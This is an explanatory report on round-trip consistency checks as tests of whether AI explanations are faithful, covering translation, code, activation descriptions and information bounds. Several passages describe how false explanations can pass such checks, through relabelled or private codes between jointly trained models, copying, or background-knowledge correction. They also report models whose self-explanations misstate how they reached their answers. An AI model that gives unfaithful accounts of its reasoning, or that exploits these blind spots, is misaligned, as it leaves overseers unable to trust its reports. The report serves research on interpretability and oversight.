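# Round-trip consistency as a test of faithfulness in AI explanations

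## What a round-trip check is and what it is meant to show

In a round-trip check, one person or program turns a source into text, a second tries to recover the source from that text alone, and the tester compares the result with the original. Translators have long checked translations this way. AI researchers now run the same check on computer programs, summaries, AI systems' explanations of their own answers, and written descriptions of the numbers inside those systems.

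Suppose Anna has the list 3, 6, 9, 12. She writes "the first four multiples of three" on a note and hands it to Ben, who has not seen the list. Ben writes 3, 6, 9, 12. Adding up the differences between the two lists at each position gives 0, a perfect score. If Anna had written only "four multiples of three", Ben might have written 6, 9, 12, 15, and the score would have been 12, reflecting the information missing from the note. But if she had written "the ages of the four Miller children, born three years apart, the youngest now three", Ben would again have recovered the list exactly, even though the note is false because the Miller children don't exist.

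### The general scheme

In general terms there is a source *x*, a text *z* that an encoder writes from it, a reconstruction *x′* that a decoder makes from *z*, and a distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) that is small when the two agree. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, scores an encoder and a decoder by the average of this distance:

*J* = E[ *d*(*x*, *D*(*z*)) ]

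Here *D* is the decoder, and E averages over many sources and over the texts the encoder might write for each. A low *J* means the decoder recovers the source well. *J* depends on the text *z* only through the decoder's output, and no term compares *z* with the facts. The score also depends on the decoder as well as the text. Anna's first note, for example, would have failed with a reader who did not know what a multiple was.

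The idea is older than computing. Human translators call it "back translation", and Mark Twain used it for comic effect. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) made it a training rule for images, under the name cycle consistency, in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. They wanted to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras but had no matched pairs to train on. So they trained one network, *G*, to go from horse to zebra and another, *F*, to go back, with a penalty whenever *F*(*G*(*x*)) differed from *x*. Because that penalty does not make *G*(*x*) look like a zebra, they also used a separate network that learned to tell generated zebras from real ones. They found that good results needed both.

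### Three forms of the check

The checks in this report involve language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another.

One form of the check regenerates an input from the output it led to, as when a translated sentence is translated back. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) uses this method to choose among answers. A small language model writes five solutions to a question. If at least three agree, the majority answer stands. If not, a separate model reads each solution and writes the question it seems to answer, and the program keeps the solution whose regenerated question is closest to the original, measured by a weighted mix of word overlap and similarity of meaning. On a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy over plain majority voting from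 44.9% to 48.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and from 69.3% to 69.6% for another with 3 billion. The regenerated question therefore gives some information about whether a solution is right, though for the larger model it added almost nothing to majority voting.

In another form of the check, the source is a model's behaviour, and the decoder has to predict it from the model's own explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader of that explanation would expect another "yes" for penguins. If the model answers "no", the prediction is wrong and the round trip fails. The decoder must face a new question because the explanation of the old one may already contain the answer. *A Positive Case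 for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. A model judges that one has heart disease and the other does not. Age made the difference, so an explanation of the first verdict that leaves age out will mislead anyone who uses it to predict the second. The distance in this form is the share of wrong predictions. Labels for single neurons are tested in much the same way, with the decoder predicting from the label when the neuron will fire.

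The remaining form of the check is applied to a model's internal computations. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every position in the text and passes a revised list to the next layer. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. It holds some of what the model has computed so far, in a form that nobody can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. The distance is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

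No dataset pairs activations with correct descriptions. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of inputs paired with the desired outputs. In place of the missing descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used summaries of the text that the model had read up to that point. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no example outputs. The model makes several attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here the score measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation, so the round trip is now used to train the model to write descriptions, not only to test finished ones. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, this goal does not require the description to be readable, or even to relate to what the activation means, and two models that train together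 could in principle drift into a private code.

### Why researchers want such a check

No one can check an explanation of a model's reasoning directly, as a bilingual reader can check a translation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, observe that the reasoning behind a language model's prediction is usually unknown and that human judgement cannot establish it. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work, gives this as the reason for the round-trip method. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers do not know what an activation encodes and so cannot check a description of it for accuracy. Instead, they count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. This is a choice about what to measure, and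 whether descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions are also accurate is a separate, empirical question.

Another way to test a claim about a model's internals is to change them and observe the effect. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Claude model answers "Austin"; when researchers swapped its internal representation of Texas for one of California, it answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this kind of intervention as the best standard available, because the test is separate from the explanation and would have exposed a wrong one. But it is laborious. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. A round trip is checked against the source itself, so it needs no human labels or review, and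 a laboratory can run it millions of times.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A round-trip check is meant to show whether a text is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and a plausible explanation as one that convinces people. A plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. A model trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce text that sounds like a human explaining, but this doesn't guarantee that the text describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

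They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Scoring explanations against correct answers has a similar flaw, because a faithful explanation of a model's mistake will look wrong.

Chen and colleagues found that a plausible explanation can mislead readers about how a model will answer related questions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. Its explanation was that BLTs contain bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. The background facts are right and the reasoning is coherent. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that it was not. Across the explanations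 they tested, plausibility was not correlated with how often readers' predictions were correct.

A round trip avoids the problem of human taste, at least when the decoder is a machine, but an explanation can still be informative without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented example. A system supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users will get better at spotting the model's errors, because the highlighting carries information about them, yet every highlight is false as an account of how the model decided. A decoder can likewise succeed with a false explanation if it carries the information the decoder needs.

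Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so none would pass a strict yes-or-no standard. Below, "faithful" and "unfaithful" mean more faithful and less faithful.

### What a text can be true of

Calling an explanation faithful also requires saying what it is faithful to. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input (what the conversation says), truths determined by the model's hidden state at a given moment, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model plans or intends. A transcript is enough to check claims about the input, but not claims about the state or the process, which are the ones that people who oversee AI systems most want.

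A model can explain a correct way to solve a problem without describing how it actually solved it. When researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. One makes a rough estimate of the sum, the other works out the last digit exactly, and the model combines the results to get 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method does give 95, but it is not the one the model used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such a guide.

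This false report would do very well on a round-trip check. A decoder who reads it and applies the school method to 47 plus 28 will predict 75, and will also be right about every other sum that the model gets right. Only the model's errors could show that the report is false, and only if they occurred where a rough estimate goes wrong rather than where a pupil forgets to carry. Inferring a matching process from matching answers requires assuming that two systems make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on faithfulness relies on this assumption, mostly without stating it. A schoolchild and a Claude model adding 36 and 59 are a counterexample, because they reach the same answer by different methods.

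Parcalabescu and Frank make the same criticism of a family of tests that edit a model's input and check whether its answers still fit its explanations. They argue that these tests measure whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The parts of the network that produce the answer and the explanation may not even share parameters.

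### Four possible outcomes

A text can pass or fail the round trip whether or not it is faithful. All four combinations occur, and translation, where faithfulness means being true to the input, provides short examples of three. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, ran sentences through the free web translators of the day. One faithful text that passed was the Russian translation of "The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak", which was reasonable and came back into English as "The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak".

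A round-trip check can fail a faithful explanation if the decoder misinterprets it. In translation, "Select this link to look at our home page" went into quite acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", so the error arose on the way back into English. Chen and colleagues imagine a similar case in which a model explains an answer with the words "Omnivores can use chopsticks" and then denies that pigs can use them. A reader will call this a contradiction, but if the model does not represent pigs as omnivores, its denial is consistent with its explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness therefore holds only if the decoder shares the relevant knowledge with the model.

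The expression "tit for tat" was translated into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", which means nothing, and then back into English as "tit for tat". The check passes even though the translation is worthless, as it does for the Miller children and the carried 1.

Mayne and colleagues give an example from GPT-5.2 of a bad explanation that correctly fails the check. The model faced a dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, so every decoder that had relied on the explanation predicted wrongly.

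How strongly a pass supports faithfulness depends on how often faithful and unfaithful texts pass. Suppose half of all texts are faithful and 90% of the faithful ones pass. If only 10% of the unfaithful texts pass, a pass raises the probability that a text is faithful from 50% to 90%, and a failure lowers it to 10%. If 80% of the unfaithful texts pass, a pass raises the probability to only 53%, while a failure lowers it to 33%. The average reconstruction score can't distinguish these two cases, so a tester has to run the check on texts already known to be false and count how many pass.

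## Sufficiency: what a successful round trip proves

A successful round trip shows sufficiency, meaning that the text carries information about its source that this particular decoder can use. A single pass can be luck, because a decoder that ignores the text will still name the right source a quarter of the time if there are four equally likely ones. Evidence for sufficiency is therefore a pass rate above what the same decoder would achieve without the text.

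### The information bound

Information theory measures what a text reveals about its source by their mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the source that comes from knowing the text. Mutual information is usually too hard to compute directly. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, showed that any decoder provides a guaranteed minimum for it:

*I*(*x*, *z*) ≥ *H*(*x*) + E[ log *q*(*x* | *z*) ]

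Here *x* is the source, *z* is the text and *I*(*x*, *z*) is their mutual information. *H*(*x*) is the entropy of the source, which measures how uncertain a reader is before seeing the text. *q*(*x* | *z*) is the probability the decoder assigns to *x* given *z*. E averages over the sources and the texts that the encoder writes for them. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

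Suppose the source is one day's weather, and sun, rain, snow and fog are equally likely. Then *H*(*x*) is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the weather. If the decoder always gives the true weather a probability of 1, the logarithm is 0 and the text carries at least 2 bits, the maximum possible. If it always gives the true weather a probability of 1/2, the logarithm is −1 and the text carries at least 1 bit. If it always gives the true weather a probability of 1/16, the bound is −2 bits, which is uninformative because mutual information can't be negative. Barber and Agakov got some negative values when they simulated receivers that separate overlapping mobile-phone signals.

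The proof starts from the fact that mutual information equals *H*(*x*) + E[ log *p*(*x* | *z*) ], where *p*(*x* | *z*) is the true probability that text *z* came from source *x*. Replacing *p* with the decoder's *q* cannot raise the average, because the true probabilities maximize it. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) notes that the shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and *q*, a measure of how much *q* differs from *p*. It is zero only when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right.

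*H*(*x*) does not depend on the encoder or decoder, so training that makes the decoder give more probability to the true source raises the bound. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) relies on this to justify training by reconstruction. Reducing the average squared distance also raises the bound if the decoder's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess.

The result still depends on which decoders the tester allows. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a family of decoders, as the amount by which the text improves the family's best prediction of the source.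 Decrypting a message increases its usable information, although no processing can increase its mutual information with anything.

One special case of their definition is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), a reconstruction score that equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the average. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear decoders with fixed uncertainty, usable information is the highest achievable FVE multiplied by the total variance of the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use FVE to score their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), pairs of models that describe activations in English and rebuild them from the description. A high FVE means the description carries a lot of information the decoder can use.

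### Relabelling the messages

Nothing in the bound depends on what the text means. *z* could be a sentence, a number or a coloured card, as long as different sources tend to produce different ones. It follows that a pair of models can exchange true texts for false ones without any change in the score:

1. Take an encoder *E* and a decoder *D*. Source *x* produces the text *E*(*x*), and the decoder returns *D*(*E*(*x*)).
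2. Choose a permutation π of the texts, which is a rule that replaces each text with one from the same collection and never replaces two texts with the same one. Its inverse, π⁻¹, restores the originals.
3. Let a new encoder write π(*E*(*x*)), and let a new decoder apply π⁻¹ to whatever it receives before decoding as *D* did.
4. The new reconstruction is *D*(π⁻¹(π(*E*(*x*)))), which is *D*(*E*(*x*)) again. Every source comes back exactly as before, so every distance and the average score *J* are unchanged.

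The table applies this to the four kinds of weather, with each sentence moved up one row.

| Source | Original sentence | Relabelled sentence | New decoder returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | "It was sunny." | "It rained." | Sun |
| Rain | "It rained." | "It snowed." | Rain |
| Snow | "It snowed." | "It was foggy." | Snow |
| Fog | "It was foggy." | "It was sunny." | Fog |

The new pair recovers every source, although none of its sentences are true. The text still carries the full 2 bits. There are 24 ways to assign the four sentences to the four kinds of weather, and all of them allow perfect recovery. Only one makes every sentence true, while nine make every sentence false.

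Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) made this argument about image translation in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. Zhu and colleagues had introduced the round-trip penalty because a network trained only to produce realistic zebras could pair horses with zebras at random. The penalty removes many bad mappings, but Galanti and colleagues showed that it can't remove a permutation that the return network undoes. Their example is a system that turns handbags into shoes of a matching style. If it turned striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped shoes, the shoes would look real and the return network would still recover every bag. Similarly, requiring fluent English as well as good reconstruction would not exclude the relabelled weather reports, because they are the same four sentences in the same proportions.

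Galanti and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such systems usually work anyway. Scrambling the pairings takes a more complicated function than preserving them, so a network just large enough for the task will tend to learn the natural mapping. In their simplest example, a network has to map one line segment onto another. Infinitely many mappings satisfy the tests, but a network with two hidden units can represent only two of them, one that keeps the points in order and one that reverses them. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) agrees that any full explanation of the method's success must consider what kinds of function the networks can represent.

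This makes a wholesale scramble of English sentences unlikely in practice, since a network would need something like a lookup table to learn it. That is a reason to trust some training methods, but you still can't tell from the score whether a scramble has happened. Less systematic falsehoods can also score well. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started training from deliberately false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible.

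### What a failure proves

A low score can mean that the text carries little information or that the decoder fails to use the information that is there, and the score doesn't separate the two. The shortfall in the bound is the information the decoder fails to use. The sentence that was translated into acceptable Italian and came back garbled is an example of this decoder failure.

A true text can also fail the test because it omits detail. Suppose each of the four kinds of weather comes in four strengths, which makes 16 equally likely sources and 4 bits of uncertainty. The report "It rained" is true of every rainy day but carries only 2 of the 4 bits, so the best decoder will name the exact source a quarter of the time. With a scrambled set of 16 detailed sentences, each false of the day it is paired with, the best decoder would name the source every time. Ranking texts by reconstruction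 would therefore put the false sentences above the true report, even for a reader who only wanted to know whether it rained.

A failed round trip proves that an explanation is unfaithful only if every faithful explanation would pass. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, prove a result of this kind for driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. Their test checks five pairs of steps for consistency, including whether the planned path carries out the stated manoeuvre. If the written reasoning determines the action, all five pairs must be consistent, so any inconsistency shows that the explanation is unfaithful. Passing all five checks does not prove faithfulness, as Parcalabescu and Frank argue of similar tests.

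Their proof assumes a checker that never makes mistakes, but round-trip decoders do, and most distance measures penalise omissions as well as errors. A failed round trip is therefore evidence against a text only if the decoder can recover similar sources from texts already known to be good and the text being tested was supposed to contain the missing detail.

### The evidential value of a pass

The likelihood ratio combines the pass rates of faithful and unfaithful texts in one number:

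P(pass given faithful) / P(pass given unfaithful)

Multiplying the odds that a text is faithful by this ratio gives the odds after a pass, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The corresponding ratio for a failure uses the two failure rates. The following example uses two invented checks and assumes that one text in five is faithful before checking, which gives odds of 1 to 4.

| | Strict check | Lenient check |
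|---|---|---|
| Faithful texts that pass | 60% | 99% |
| Unfaithful texts that pass | 3% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 20 | 1.1 |
| Probability of faithfulness after a pass | 83% | 22% |
| Probability of faithfulness after a failure | 9% | 2% |

The lenient check passes more faithful texts, but it is useful only for rejecting texts. A pass on the strict check is strong evidence of faithfulness, although the check rejects 40% of faithful texts. With the relabelled weather reports, the false sentences pass as often as the true ones did, so the ratio of their pass rates is exactly 1, and repeating the check would not help tell them apart.

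Denamganaï measured both pass rates for one kind of error. The experiment used an NLA's decoder to turn each explanation back into an activation, then found the closest match among 40 real activations. The match was correct for 95.0% of the NLA's original explanations and 94.9% of the versions that another model had rewritten to make one or more claims false. If a correct match counts as a pass, the likelihood ratio is about 1.001, so a pass is almost no evidence that an explanation is free of this kind of error. Denamganaï assumes that the original explanations were true, so the ratio describes how the check treats an error inserted into an otherwise acceptable text.

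The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Šekrst and Geld apply this standard to claims in NLA descriptions. The denominator of the likelihood ratio quantifies it as the probability that the text would pass if the claim were false. A pass is stronger evidence for the claim when this probability is lower.

### When a pass counts toward truth

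The best defense of round-trip checks is that a false addition will produce a visible mismatch if the decoder takes words literally. If Anna's note had been "the first five multiples of three", Ben would have written 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, and the extra number would have exposed the mistake.

To make this reply exact, let *M*(*z*) be the set of all sources that the text *z* is true of, taking its words in their ordinary sense. For "It rained", *M*(*z*) contains every rainy day. A literal decoder always returns a member of *M*(*z*). If *z* is false of its source *x*, then *x* lies outside *M*(*z*), so the decoder can't return *x*. Its reconstruction will be at least as far from *x* as the nearest member of *M*(*z*) is. If the comparison can detect a difference of that size, every false text fails, and a pass proves that the text is true of its source. This argument depends on several assumptions.

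The decoder must interpret words in their ordinary sense. The relabelled weather decoder fails this condition because it interprets "It rained" as sun. A decoder with background knowledge can fail it too. Suppose a source document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the encoder's summary places it in Lyon. The decoder may use its background knowledge to correct "Lyon" to "Paris", and the false summary then passes.

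A decoder that never trained with the encoder is much more likely to meet this condition, because the two have had no chance to develop a private code. An outsider who read the relabelled reports, for example, would get all four days wrong. When the only available decoder did train with the encoder, testers can have an outside model reword the text first. Denamganaï found that the typical rewording moved an NLA's reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to an unrelated explanation did, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only small losses after paraphrasing or translation into French. These results suggest that the decoders mostly relied on ordinary meanings. They don't show that the explanations were true, because an accurate paraphrase keeps any false claims in the original.

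Copying must not be enough to pass the test. If Anna writes "3, 6, 9, 12, all of them prime", Ben will probably use the numbers and ignore the comment, because no list fits both. The comment makes a false claim about the source, but it doesn't affect the score. In an NLA, the encoder can similarly quote the text that the model was reading, and the decoder, itself a language model, can work out much of the activation from the quote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete copying by limiting descriptions to under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and training on longer passages, but they still find that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences.

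The comparison must also be sensitive enough to detect the error. In one of Denamganaï's examples, an explanation makes nine claims, including that the user is asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" makes only that claim false. Denamganaï measures reconstruction error as the angle between the original activation and the rebuilt one, which is about 22 degrees even for unedited explanations. Edits that falsified a single claim increased it by 0.06 degrees on average. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Any threshold strict enough to reject the false versions would also reject most of the true rewordings.

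Finally, the claim has to be about the source that the tester compares. The note about the Miller children says something false about a family, but it passes even with a perfectly literal reader because the tester compares only the numbers. A description of an activation can likewise pass while including a false account of what the activation does, which is why Šekrst and Geld argue that NLAs identify activations without explaining them.

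The output of an NLA decoder appears to depend partly on the literal meaning of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of an activation from Claude Opus 4.6, recorded as the model was about to complete a couplet ending in "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the decoder and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". The decoder had evidently turned the word "mouse" into something that also represented mice within the model.

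They also deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, as the literal-decoder argument implies. But they found noisy results for individual descriptions and call the decoder only a weak verifier of single claims. False claims related to the text's subject also helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, so a false claim can be useful to the decoder because it is close to the truth.

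*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates the two properties by calling a claim grounded if altering it makes the reconstruction worse, whether or not the claim is true. Every sentence in the relabelled weather reports is grounded in this sense. For a sunny day, the report "It rained" is false, but replacing it with any of the other three sentences stops the decoder from returning sun.

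## Regenerating the source from a translation, a program or a formal statement

A translation, a description of a program and a formal version of a theorem should all keep everything that matters in the source. A true text is therefore less likely to fail the round trip merely because it leaves something out, and a mismatch ought to mean that either the encoder or the decoder made an error. It is hard to tell which of them made the error. Two errors can also cancel, leaving no mismatch to detect.

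### Attributing errors

Suppose an encoder writes a correct text with probability *a*. The decoder recovers the source from a correct text with probability *b* and from an incorrect one with probability *c*. The pass rate is then

P(pass) = *ab* + (1 − *a*)*c*

A tester can't work out the encoder's accuracy from a pass rate of 72% alone, because the pass rate depends on three unknowns. If errors never cancel (*c* = 0), the encoder could be right 90% of the time and the decoder 80%, or the other way round. The encoder could also be right only 60% of the time, if the decoder recovers the source from 90% of the correct texts (*b*) and 45% of the incorrect ones (*c*).

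One solution is to make one direction of the round trip exact. *CycleChart* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on charts that ordinary software draws from a written specification. The software doesn't make mistakes, so if the specification recovered from the picture is wrong, the error came from the model.

Another way is to try a second decoder on the same text. Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026), in *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, had language models write sets of news headlines to match settings from 0 to 1 for six qualities, such as formality and certainty. A language model that read the headlines recovered the settings only roughly and mixed some of them up. The researchers also fed the headlines, as text and synthetic speech, to a program that predicts brain activity, and trained a decoder to recover the settings from its predictions.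 This decoder did better. Its input came entirely from the headlines, so they must have contained information that the first decoder missed. The second decoder had the advantage of at least 10,000 training examples, from which it could learn how these language models expressed each setting.

### Translation

Somers gave single-sentence examples of good translations that were garbled when translated back, and of meaningless ones that returned the original perfectly. He then tested whether such accidents average out over longer texts. Five free web translators each translated four texts of about 100 sentences and translated the results back. Somers scored the forward translations against human ones and the round trips against the originals, using BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases two texts share. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation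 and 0 is none. With a different measure of word overlap the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

A second experiment compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, with three hard ones. The forward scores were higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

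According to Somers, these systems fell back on word-for-word translation when they could not analyse a sentence, and the return trip reversed the substitutions. One sentence about a Russian court case was translated into bad German and came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us". It still had a respectable BLEU score of 0.59 because about two thirds of the original words had survived. The problem therefore lies partly in using BLEU to compare the texts, rather than in either translation, and Somers accepted that human judges might have reached a different result.

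Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, attribute the poor correlations to copying. Older statistical systems, which translated with phrase tables learned from pairs of texts, left unknown words untranslated. One such system copied the English word "Biotech" into its German output, so the word came back unchanged. A better system wrote "Biotechnologie", which came back as "Biotechnology" and scored lower because it didn't match the original.

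To test this explanation, they built statistical systems for six language pairs. When the systems copied unknown words, the correlation between forward and round-trip scores lay between −0.90 and −1.00. When they dropped unknown words instead, it lay between 0.99 and 1.00. Each figure comes from only a handful of outputs, so the evidence is weaker than these values imply. Rank correlation lay between −0.40 and 0.20 with copying and between 0.20 and 1.00 without it, which suggests that a few extreme scores dominate the near-perfect correlations. But the change was in the same direction for every language pair.

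Neural systems copy about half as often, and mostly names that are the same in both languages. For three of them, Zhuo and colleagues predicted forward scores from round-trip scores, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.80 to 0.96 across language pairs. Some of that correlation probably arises because certain languages are hard to translate in both directions. Ranking five competing systems on the same language pair is a stricter test, and there the average correlation was 0.58 when the round trip began with text in the source language, as an ordinary user's check would. It was 0.86 when the trip began in the target language, presumably because the translation step being tested then comes last and its output is compared directly with the starting text.

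The check is weaker still for individual sentences, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. A round trip can therefore rank systems fairly well while still being a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is right.

Copying works best when the same system translates both ways, so Zhuo and colleagues also sent each system's output back through all its competitors and averaged the results. They tested this by adding two copying systems to five that translated normally. When each system translated its own output back, the correlation between predicted and actual quality was −0.40. With the averaged results it was 0.92, and the copying systems could be identified every time. Moon, Cho and Park (2020) found in *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation* that it matters less which system translates back if the comparison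 is based on meaning instead of shared words.

Researchers now use round trips to rank language models. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, report a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test had a correlation of −0.09 with the same ratings. The sample is small, with three models in two versions each, and the ratings reflect general use rather than translation. Skorobogat and colleagues also found that models reproduced awkward wording when instructed to translate faithfully, although a capable model might be expected to repair a bad translation on the way back, which would raise *c*.

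*M-GATE* (2026) translates the same 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, making the return translation in a separate request so that the model can't see the original. It acknowledges that the score mixes the quality of the forward and backward translations. It also treats scores as comparable across languages because the sentences are the same, but languages differ in what they preserve. *SemMT* (2020) points out that nouns in Chinese and Japanese have the same form in the singular and the plural. A round trip through either language can therefore lose the difference between one dog and several even when both translations are correct.

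### Programs

Code has an advantage over ordinary prose, because a computer can run the original and the reconstruction and compare what they do. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, use the following procedure:

1. A language model reads a file in which the researchers have marked a few lines, and describes those lines in at most 128 characters.
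2. The researchers delete the lines and put the description in their place as a comment.
3. The same model writes new code from the comment and the surrounding file.
4. The project's own unit tests, which are small programs that check for expected results, run on the new code. It scores 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

Round-trip correctness (RTC) is the average score over several descriptions and reconstructions:

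RTC(*x*) = (1 / *N*<sub>f</sub>*N*<sub>b</sub>) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> Σ<sub>*x′*</sub> sim(*x′*, *x*)

Here *x* is the original code, *y* is one of *N*<sub>f</sub> descriptions, *x′* is one of *N*<sub>b</sub> reconstructions from that description, and sim is the score from the tests.

The surrounding file may already make the missing lines obvious. The researchers therefore repeat the second half with the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of the description, and subtract the resulting pass rate from the RTC. The difference, which they call the lift, measures how much the description helped this decoder.

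The table shows four of the seven models tested on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. In the ordinary test, models write code from human-written descriptions.

| Model | Ordinary test | RTC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 3.7 points |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 points |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 points |

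Across all seven models, RTC had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary score, so it ranks models well without any human descriptions. But RTC alone doesn't show whether the descriptions helped. PaLM 2-S passed 8.3% of its round trips, yet the lift shows that its descriptions contributed nothing, so none of those passes was evidence for the descriptions.

An example from Allamanis and colleagues shows how failures are attributed in practice. The original lines are part of a function that tracks recently seen items, and they lower the count for the oldest item when the function's list is full. Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of these lines. The first left out the condition that the list must be full, the second included it, and the third was wrong. All three reconstructions were reasonable readings of their descriptions, so the encoder caused both failures, and the RTC was 1/3. The second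 reconstruction passed partly by luck. Its description said to "discard the oldest element", and the decoder wrote code that removed the element from the list, whereas the original only looked at it. The tests still passed because this kind of list drops its oldest element automatically when a new one arrives.

The same method can test descriptions of edits. One edit replaced the name "localhost" with the address 127.0.0.1, and a decoder reproduced the edited code exactly from each of Gemini Pro's three descriptions. One description added that the purpose was "to avoid potential conflicts on a dual-stacked machine". This was a guess, since the edited code gives no reason for the change, and the decoder doesn't need a reason to make the replacement. A perfect score therefore supports the description's account of the change but not of the programmer's motive. The round-trip score was still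 a better guide than similarity to the human reference, which the descriptions hardly matched because it was a reviewer's comment about something unrelated.

Copying is possible here too. Allamanis and colleagues note that an encoder could copy the code instead of describing it, and that training a model to raise its score could encourage this. They limit descriptions to 128 characters, which makes copying harder, but the shortest passages they took from real projects had only 32 characters and would have fitted.

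### Formal statements and certificates

Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to state the theorem in a formal language. The proof checker can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. To check that, back-translation uses a language model to turn the formal statement back into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original.

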